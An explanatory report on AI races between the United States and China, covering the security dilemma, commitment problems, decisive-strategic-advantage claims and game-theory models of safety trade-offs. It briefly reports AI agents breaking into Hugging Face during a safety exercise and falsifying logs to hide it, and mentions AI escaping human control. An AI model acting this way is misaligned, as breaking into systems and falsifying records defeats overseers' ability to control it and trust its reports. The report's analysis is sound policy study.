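# AI arms races between competing states: why regulation is hard when rivals distrust each other

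## What a race between distrustful states is

An AI race is a competition in which states speed up their development of artificial intelligence because each fears what a rival could do with a lead. The main one today is between the United States and China. Both governments admit that advanced AI could go badly wrong, and both might be safer if they both slowed down, but neither does because each expects the other to keep going. Scholars of international politics studied the same problem earlier in naval and nuclear arms races, and most of the vocabulary used to describe AI races comes from that work.

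### Who is racing, and with what

The United States is ahead in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by the American broadcaster VOA, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and he thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation. In November 2026, days after Washington moved to tighten China's access to chip technology, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised to cooperate more on AI, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. At a summit of Pacific leaders in the same city, Trump said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). By SI, or superintelligence, Trump means AI in general. Researchers use the word for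 AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, which does not yet exist. From here on, this report uses it in the researchers' sense, except when quoting US officials.

Private firms build the systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A government that wanted to slow down would have to restrain companies that are also racing one another. The think tank CEPA points out in *AI and Arms Races* that these firms are driven by profit and that the leading ones do not make weapons. CEPA also warns that there are so many statistics on who leads, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that selective use of them can support any story.

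Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single system can write software, answer medical questions and work as an "agent", taking actions online with little supervision. Agents have given both governments new reason to worry. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

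Compute is the processing power that trains and runs these systems. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Compute comes from specialised chips in very large data centres, so it is the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily see and count. The need for compute also limits the number of competitors. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that only well-resourced states with AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could hope to build superintelligence first. They name the United States with its allies, and possibly China.

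### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. This is the security dilemma, and the standard account of it is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. One of his examples is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Other countries had to worry about it whatever Britain intended.

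Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. This is partly a question of money, whether a dollar of defence can offset a dollar of attack, and partly one of timing, whether it pays to strike first with the forces already in hand. The second is whether preparations for attack look different from preparations for defence. A line of forts, for example, cannot occupy a neighbour's territory. If the two look different, peaceful states can recognise one another, and they get warning when a state starts buying weapons for attack. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike, because even a state that wants only peace must then arm like an aggressor.

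Whether AI favours attack depends on how large a lead can get, and how quickly. Katzke and Futerman describe the extreme case, in which superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, capability would have to increase suddenly, and the system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that now protects the great powers from one another. If both conditions held, no amount of defensive spending would save the country in second place, and it would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project finished. If capability increases gradually, rivals stay roughly equal and can wait and see. Nobody has settled which of these cases is right, and the value of winning the race depends on it.

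A more modest version of the race doesn't involve superintelligence. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Paul Scharre, 2021) describes militaries that automate to react faster, which forces their opponents to automate too, until the fighting moves too fast for human commanders to keep up. Every side ends up with less control over the war and no lasting advantage.

AI is dual use, with both civilian and military purposes, so a state's possession of it does not reveal the state's intent. Katzke and Futerman concede that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems are nearly indistinguishable, and they therefore expect arms control for AI as a whole to fail. They make an exception for superintelligence, because such a project would need the very largest data centres, which are easy to spot, and would not yet be part of the ordinary economy. This exception seems weaker than they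 suggest, because the firms that run the largest training projects also sell products, so a giant data centre does not prove that a project is strategic. They also acknowledge that such a project would be harder to identify if training were spread over many sites or used more efficient methods.

### Two games

Game theory offers two simple models of the choice. In both, each state can hold back or race, and each would rather both hold back than both race. The models differ in whether a state would rather race or hold back when its rival holds back.

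In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a state is to race while its rival holds back. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. The table ranks the four outcomes for one state, and the rival's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | second best | worst |
| **State races** | best | third best |

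In a trust dilemma, joint restraint is the best outcome. A state will hold back if it is sure enough that its rival will too, and race otherwise. Jervis calls this game the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a rabbit.

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | best | worst |
| **State races** | second best | third best |

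Officials do not always notice that joint restraint is an option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways towards Seistan, on the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum described what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but not if neither did. It concluded that Britain should build.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state should prefer a mutual halt and race only out of fear that the other will. They address people who already believe that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. If it would be, racing for it risks provoking a rival to go to war to stop it. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would also be a catastrophe for its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overturn democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude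 that these dangers make winning the race worse than a mutual halt.

The political scientist James Fearon raises a good objection to this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He finds it farfetched that two states which both truly preferred restraint would fail to reach it, since they could simply talk. If he is right, a race that continues despite repeated summits must have some other cause. Jervis would reply that talk counts for little when a mistake is fatal, just as a starving hunter takes the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his friends. He cites the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates wrote that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

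Leaders also have to believe the dangers are real. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good". Someone who believes that will probably rank a solo lead above a mutual halt, and may prefer an open race to any halt. In that last case neither table applies, because the government does not want a limit and would not agree to one even if it trusted its rival.

### What "distrust" can mean

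Distrust between Washington and Beijing can mean any of three doubts, and resolving one may not resolve the others.

A state may doubt its rival's aims. America may not know whether China is building AI for its own security or to dominate, or what China thinks America is doing. States can be too suspicious or too trusting. Jervis describes states that arm against a neighbour who meant no harm, but also the British in the 1930s, who treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

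A state may instead doubt that its rival is complying now. The remedy is verification, in which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. But Katzke and Futerman describe a transparency-security trade-off, an idea they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also show the inspector things of military value, and a state may accept a race to avoid that exposure.

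States also doubt whether a rival will comply later. Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, because minds change and new people take office. Fearon showed that the difficulty remains even if nobody's mind changes. He reasoned that because fighting is costly, two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. They sometimes cannot because of a commitment problem, in which one state would later gain by breaking the settlement and both know it.

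Fearon's main case is a rising power facing a declining one. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, since the promise might save it from attack today. But nothing will stop it from demanding more once it is stronger, so the declining state may attack early because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In Fearon's account, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and neither is greedy. His example is 1914, when a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, although he doubts that this logic alone caused the war.

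The same reasoning applies to an agreement to slow AI. Suppose inspectors confirm compliance and each side believes the other wants only safety. If a few months of sudden or secret work could still produce a decisive lead, either side will be tempted to take the chance if it gets one, and both know this when they sign. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the run-up to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly from the commitment problem. Fearon mentions that the rising state could reduce the problem by handing over or limiting some of its new strength, but VOA notes that Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's lead with China.

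### When the rival gains more

A deal that would make two states better off can still fail because one would gain more than the other. Scholars call this a problem of relative gains. If the United States and China both froze work on frontier AI, they would avoid some danger, but China has reason to refuse because a freeze would preserve the American lead. The United States also has reason not to slow down alone, since that would let China close the gap.

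States often worry about a rival's share because the thing they are dividing is a source of future power. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns could have spared them, but they expected him to use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wished to avoid. AI chips resemble those islands because conceding them changes what each side can demand later.

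### Why nobody can enforce a bargain

A government can get competitors within its own country out of this kind of trap. Scharre gives the example of stock markets, where automated trading can make prices collapse within moments. Regulators halt trading when prices move too fast, so all the traders have to stop together, whether or not they trust one another.

States have no such regulator. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so each has little reason to trust the other's promise. Rivals can often deter cheating by threatening to punish it in the next round, but here the loser of the first round is dead and cannot retaliate. The United States and China each have nuclear weapons and a veto in the United Nations Security Council, which can order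 binding measures against a state. No third party can compel either of them, so an agreement between them lasts only as long as both prefer keeping it to breaking it.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for this competition. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and most of its benefits to a country will come from outside the military. He also applies a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who says an arms race requires abnormal growth in military spending, above 10 per cent a year against a historical norm of 4 to 5. Bloomberg Government estimated Pentagon spending on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. That estimate is too old to be much of a guide to 2026. Scharre's point that AI is a general-purpose technology has held up better,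 and it explains why an observer learns so little from counting weapons.

Scharre has a narrower worry, that states afraid of falling behind will field systems before testing them properly. He points to the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the case shows that haste can be dangerous but not how much haste a race adds. A later order from Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, offers some evidence on that. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, he ordered AI into a variety of military systems on the ground that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means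 the match between what people intend and what the AI does.

From here on, "AI race" has the wider sense given in the opening sentence, whether or not weapons budgets are rising. A commercial system counts if a government speeds up its development because it fears a rival. Competition between firms for customers counts only if their governments start treating it as a security matter.

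## The claim that the leader in AI will dominate its rivals

How hard a state races depends on how much it thinks a lead is worth. A state that expects the winner only to get better software a few months early can tolerate losing, so it can accept some risk in agreeing to limits. But if it believes the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, it will expect any loss to be permanent, and no inspection regime will seem safe enough. The claim that the leader in AI will gain such an advantage depends on several separate predictions, some much less certain than others, though heads of government now state it as fact.

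### Where the claim comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good was writing about people and machines and did not discuss countries.

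The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered rivalry between AI projects in *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage". He compared the leading project's head start over the next one with how long an intelligence explosion lasts. If projects are months apart and the explosion takes days, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none dominates.

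Politicians have made the claim without conditions. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will become the ruler of the world. In a less often quoted part of his answer, he said he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed military version of the claim in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and superintelligence to follow soon after. He wrote, as quoted by Katzke and Futerman, that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman judged at the time that this view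 had not yet changed American policy much, and that most of Washington had the much milder aim of a general lead in technology.

Donald Trump made this claim with increasing certainty during 2026. In July he said that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period", according to Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026). He dropped the "probably" in his speech to the United Nations on 22 September, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduces in part. On 20 November he told reporters at the White House that "whoever wins SI wins", according to a White House summary quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). Frudd (2026) reports in The Epoch Times that Trump ranked the United States first and China second, with no other country close.

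Trump has not specified what the winner would gain. He has drawn comparisons with the internet, the Industrial Revolution and, in an interview that The Next Web's *‘Data centres could be bigger than oil’* reports, oil. The Industrial Revolution let Britain force open Chinese ports in the 1840s, so an industrial lead over a country that has not industrialised can be crushing. But Britain never dominated Germany or the United States, which also industrialised. If AI spread gradually, the leader would likewise not dominate rivals that developed it too. Despite his slogan, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi at the same briefing. He explained that AI "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

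### AI that speeds up AI research

Most of the case for a decisive lead depends on Good's feedback loop, because it is the only proposed way for a small lead to become a huge one quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI systems could help write the software and run the experiments that produce the next systems. They might also help design better chips and manufacture more of them. The paper says the early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

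Using AI to speed up AI research doesn't necessarily lead to runaway growth. Suppose each doubling of an AI's capability also doubles the speed of research. The next doubling comes sooner only if it needs less than twice as much work as the last one. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work, and the current one takes four months, the next will take three months, the one after that two and a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take only sixteen months in total, so some physical limit has to stop the process. If each doubling instead needs three times the work of the last, the intervals become four months, six, nine and thirteen and a half, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

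The philosopher David Thorstad argues for the fizzle in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), partly because good ideas get harder to find. In a famous example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence for a fizzle than it looks, because chip density doubled about every two years over that period, or roughly twenty times. Each doubling therefore needed only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before, which is well inside the explosive range by the test above.

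The weak point is the other half of the test, the assumption that doubling capability doubles the speed of research. Researchers also need chips to run experiments and time for the experiments to finish, so a laboratory with twice as many programmers but no more computers would not get results twice as fast. The main open question is how much faster it would get them, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure this.

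Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that offers some support for a large speed-up. More than half of those who answered gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But they were guessing about a situation nobody has seen, and their expertise was in building AI, not forecasting whole economies.

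### What a few months' lead is worth

The growth rate matters more than the length of the lead. If capability doubles every *T* months and a state is *L* months ahead, its capability is 2 to the power *L*/*T* times its rival's. The table gives this factor for three leads and three growth rates.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 month** | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
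| **4 months** | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| **7 months** | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

The table includes a seven-month lead because that is close to the real gap, as far as anyone has measured it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. If capability doubles every four months, a seven-month lead makes the leader about three times as capable as its rival. That is a real advantage, but far too small to subdue a nuclear power. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader 128 times as capable.

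An AI system that can manage software projects three times as long does not make its owner's army three times as strong, and nobody has a formula for converting one kind of gain into the other.

Suppose the follower is on the same path as the leader, seven months behind. When growth speeds up, the ratio between them widens enormously, but the delay is still seven months. If growth then slows, because the easy improvements or the chips have run out, the follower reaches the same place seven months later and the advantage disappears. A leader who wants to turn a temporary lead into permanent domination therefore has to do something irreversible in that window, such as disarming a rival. Half a year of greater wealth would not be enough. Theft shrinks the window, because a rival that copies the leader's newest system does not have to repeat the work. Rendall and colleagues mention writers who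 think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

Epoch's estimate covers models that outsiders can test, and either country may have better ones in its laboratories. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. The RedState article, for example, puts the number of AI data centres at 376 in China and between 4,767 and 5,427 in the United States, depending on how one counts. Even an agreed total would be a poor guide to who is ahead, since one giant site can hold more computing power than hundreds of small ones.

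The same article calls data centres the dreadnoughts of our time, after the British battleship of 1906. But HMS *Dreadnought* made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany had much less ground to make up in the next round of building. Similarly, if AI takes a sudden leap, today's stock of chips and models may be a poor guide to who gains from it.

### Cyber operations

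A state with much better AI might break into a rival's power grid, banks or military networks faster than the rival could repair them. To dominate the rival this way, the attacker would have to find weaknesses across many systems at once, keep its access despite the rival's response, and do damage that the rival could not answer by other means.

Secret access to a rival's computer systems is hard to use as a threat. The easiest way to make the threat believable is to reveal some of the access, which shows the victim where to look. Access that stays secret may be devastating in a war, but a state can't use it to coerce anyone in peacetime. Secret access can also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that its systems are already compromised, so both sides think they can win.

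Defenders can use AI to find and fix the same flaws. In an interview that Frudd reports, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. He is partly right, because a defender with the stronger system should find more flaws before the attacker does. But he also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is wrong, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's models. A lead over China doesn't protect against accidents with American systems, and American firms may cause more of them if they hurry to keep that lead.

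### Finding or disabling nuclear forces

To have a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, a state must be able to overcome nuclear deterrence, which requires stopping almost all retaliation. Katzke and Futerman's reason is that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city to do so.

Rendall and colleagues list people's fears that AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker can destroy them, or run a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. An attack on command systems might also stop the order to retaliate from arriving.

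An attacker has to meet a very high standard. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines and a hundred mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 110 is only about one in three. Even at 99.9 per cent each, the chance that something survives is about one in ten, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real targets, so it would be risking its own cities on a prediction that the attack would work. However, assuming independence makes the defender look safer than it may be. One flaw in a shared communications network could disable many weapons at once, which makes command systems a more worrying target than the submarines.

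In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will make any great power confident enough to attempt a disarming strike. Finding all of a rival's nuclear forces at once is very hard, and the threatened state could adapt by building more launchers, adding decoys or moving its weapons more often. In an essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, James Fearon agrees and thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. AI could also help the defender by making some nuclear forces easier to hide.

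The best reply is that these are judgements about technology that people already understand. Rendall and colleagues relay a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon objects that nobody can usefully define something that is by hypothesis beyond our conception. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. They have a point, but it doesn't show that this danger is probable. Seawater blocks radio waves and most light however clever the searcher is. A better mind might find a way around this that nobody has thought of, or there may not be one, and the gorilla comparison doesn't help estimate which is more likely.

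A large technical lead does not always let a country dictate terms to its rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and did not want another world war, so the outcome might have been different if a less scrupulous country had held the monopoly and had more bombs.

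Even if nuclear deterrence survives, the belief that an AI lead brings dominance could do harm. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike may make states quick to fire in a crisis. A government that doubts its submarines are safe might let commanders fire without orders from the capital, or automate part of the decision. The leader in AI would then face a more dangerous rival without having gained any power over it.

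### Economic growth, and Ding's objection

An economic lead takes much longer to become decisive. Suppose AI lets one country grow by 30 per cent a year while its rival grows by 3 per cent. Both figures are invented, and no large economy has grown at anywhere near 30 per cent. After four months, the faster country's economy has grown by about 8 per cent relative to its rival's. The ratio between the two economies takes about five years to triple. The leader therefore has to keep its advantage for years without the rival copying the technology, and a seven-month lead in developing the best model does not guarantee that.

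In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power when a country spreads them across its whole economy, and he doubts that leading in invention is what matters. Spreading them takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States pulled ahead economically, and Ding gives much of the credit to the wide spread of machine tools and of the mechanics and engineers who could use them. When Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding thinks the broader American base of computer engineers was an important reason.

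If Ding is right about AI, the country with the best model in any given month may not be the one that gains most from AI. Limiting the few most powerful systems would sacrifice much less than Trump's slogan implies, since most of the gains would come from using existing systems in hospitals, factories and offices. Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. An American government that accepted his whole argument would have less reason to panic about a Chinese laboratory catching up.

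Factories had to rebuild around the electric motor, and workers had to learn new trades, but Aschenbrenner expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that a firm can employ much as it would a person. Such a system would bring its own skills, so the shortage of engineers that slowed earlier technologies would matter less. This is probably the strongest objection to reasoning from past technologies, though it works best for jobs done entirely at a computer. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, among them Fearon and Scharre, who point out that even brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

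### Denying access to others

A leader can also gain an advantage by deciding who may use its technology. In June 2026 the US government briefly suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's strongest models. American companies usually run their models in data centres they control, so a foreign customer can lose access overnight, whereas a buyer keeps a machine tool or a tank once it has been delivered.

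This kind of power works only on people who depend on the product and have nothing comparable to switch to, so it is strongest against allies and customers. A ban would deprive China of better models, but it would still have its own. Other countries have alternatives too, since Bessent complained, according to Frudd's report, that foreign models were multiplying and that most of them were Chinese. Each suspension also gives customers a reason not to rely on the supplier.

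American controls on chip exports are a slower form of denial, because a rival that cannot buy enough chips may be unable to build competitive models. But the rival may start making its own chips. Asked about sales of chips to China, Trump said that if America doesn't sell them, "they'll make them themselves", KJZZ reported. Denial therefore gives the leader a decisive advantage only if it can do something decisive before its rival has substitutes.

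### Who would hold the power

Talk of "America" or "China" winning obscures who would control the system. A company trains it, and the company's engineers know how it works. The government can order the company to cut off users, or could seize the system. The head of government may try to use that authority without consulting anyone else.

Trump's announcement on data centres, made at the same briefing as his remark about winning, shows how loose this arrangement currently is. He said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and added, "I haven't even said that to my people", according to RedState's *Trump Has a Nasty Surprise for Big Tech* (2026). Trump was claiming personal authority over where the industry builds, on the ground that the race is a matter of national security. The Vanguard USA points out that only Congress can impose a tax, so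 the constitution did not allow him to do this alone.

A superintelligence strong enough to overcome a rival's army could presumably overcome such obstacles too, which is why Katzke and Futerman see it as a danger to democracy. They add that racing makes this worse, because a project run quickly and in secret leaves the public no say. A foreign government also has reason to care about this, because it may trust the current president and still not know whether a successor or a company will control the system in five years. Rendall and colleagues point out that if the system escapes human control, the AI itself would be the dominant power.

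### The case for winning first

Many people want the United States to win the AI race because they take the dangers of AI seriously. They believe somebody will build superintelligence fairly soon. If a mutual halt is unrealistic, they argue, it matters a great deal who builds it first and how large their lead is.

Aschenbrenner's main argument is that a project with a two-year lead can use some of that time to make its system safe, while one with a rival two months behind can't stop to investigate a worrying test result. He adds that a large lead would make bargaining with China easier. Once China saw that it was going to lose, the United States could offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules that all sides kept. He thinks China would have little reason to accept limits while it still expected to win.

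Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar plan, which he called an "entente" strategy, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build up its AI quickly and slow its adversaries' access to key equipment. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support. Eventually its opponents would find it better to join than to compete. Amodei hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies have the upper hand.

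The argument about time is sound but limited. A laboratory with no close rival has more freedom to be careful, and even people who favour a treaty should prefer that the leader have some slack. But a lead improves safety only if the leader gives up part of it. A laboratory seven months ahead can pause for at most seven months before its rival catches up. Such a pause conflicts with Bessent's "We must stay ahead", since every month spent on caution shrinks the lead. A government that believes "whoever wins SI wins" will find it very hard to give up any of its lead. Racing may also make all the competitors less careful, which would defeat its purpose.

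Bargaining from strength can also alarm rivals. Amodei sees 1991 as the year democracy won, but Moscow sees it as the year the Soviet state collapsed, and China's leaders have studied that collapse closely to avoid repeating it. Katzke and Futerman observe that language like Amodei's gives both governments good reason to fear for their security. The offer to share benefits also faces Fearon's commitment problem, because China would have to stop competing first and then rely on the promise being kept.

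The plan also assumes that the rival is in the same race. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they worry that an American sprint could change that. The United States would also have no guarantee of winning.

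## Models of the race: when rivals give up safety

People who want to win the race and people who want to halt it both accept that haste makes AI more dangerous. It is less clear how much caution competitors give up because they have a rival, or whether a government that understands the danger would race anyway. Several researchers have studied these questions with game-theory models, which assign numbers to what each competitor wants and knows. Because the researchers chose those numbers, the models can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do. But they show which assumptions make a race dangerous, and small changes in those assumptions can make a reckless race safe.

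### Skimping on precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work starts from. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

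A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 1 − e if another team does, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Even a government with no particular quarrel with its rivals should put e close to 1 if it agrees with Trump that "whoever wins SI wins".

The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting corners, but if µ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins.

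Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then face the same choice. In equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its own choice alone, they all pick the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and letting another team win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

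s = µ/(en), up to a ceiling of 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the safety level s is 1/2 and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity is 0.5, s rises to 1 and the risk disappears.

If each team knows its own capability x but not anyone else's, its equilibrium safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. A weak team is unlikely to win if it is careful, so it takes more risk. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, this gives s = x/2. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 2/3, the mean of the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3.

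If every team knows the others' capabilities, safety depends on the capability gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. When the leader picks safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore picks s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the runner-up gains nothing by competing. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), s is only 0.2, so the leader has a four in five chance of causing a disaster.

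The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with µ = 1.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **e = 0.5** | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster in every column because a team that minds its rival's success less has less reason to risk a disaster to prevent it. The reduction is smallest when each team knows only its own strength, because a team that knows it is weak still takes that risk.

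More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also increases the risk. At full enmity, if each team knows only its own capability, the strongest possible team picks s = 1/2, the same as an ignorant team, and every weaker team picks less. When both capabilities are public, the leader is more careful than an ignorant team only if its lead exceeds one half, which happens a quarter of the time. More competitors also increase the risk in this example. With five teams at full enmity, the three risks rise to 0.80, 0.83 and 0.83.

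In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI projects were close to the case of total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. The race between the United States and China is now further from that case, because outsiders can test the models each country releases.

The model is not an argument against inspections, because it includes no treaty and no cheating. Teams choose their safety level once, and they can't make promises, check on one another or punish anyone. The dangerous knowledge in the model is about capability (c), whereas an inspector who confirmed that a rival was taking precautions would be reporting its safety level (s). Real inspections may reveal both, which again raises the transparency-security trade-off. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals who build trust could agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium,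 but they don't model what would keep such an agreement in place.

### How much luck decides the race

In that model the highest score always wins, even by a hair. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up, limit it to two states and add luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the chance that the first state wins is

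exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 1, a state with a lead of 0.2 in its score wins 55 per cent of the time. At m = 10 it wins 88 per cent of the time, and as m grows without limit the result approaches Armstrong's rule that the leader always wins.

A race is usually more dangerous when a tiny lead decides the winner, because even a small cut in safety can then be worth the risk. If the outcome is mostly luck, cutting safety adds risk but does little to improve a state's chance of winning.

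Luck also changes the finding about knowledge. If two states can see that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to compete and the leader has room to take precautions. If they can see that they are close, both cut precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer on balance than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes safer when m falls below 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. Below that point, two well-matched states quickly restore their precautions, because cutting them no longer helps much. A state that knows only its own weakness restores them more slowly. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge in their model, but no government could arrange it.

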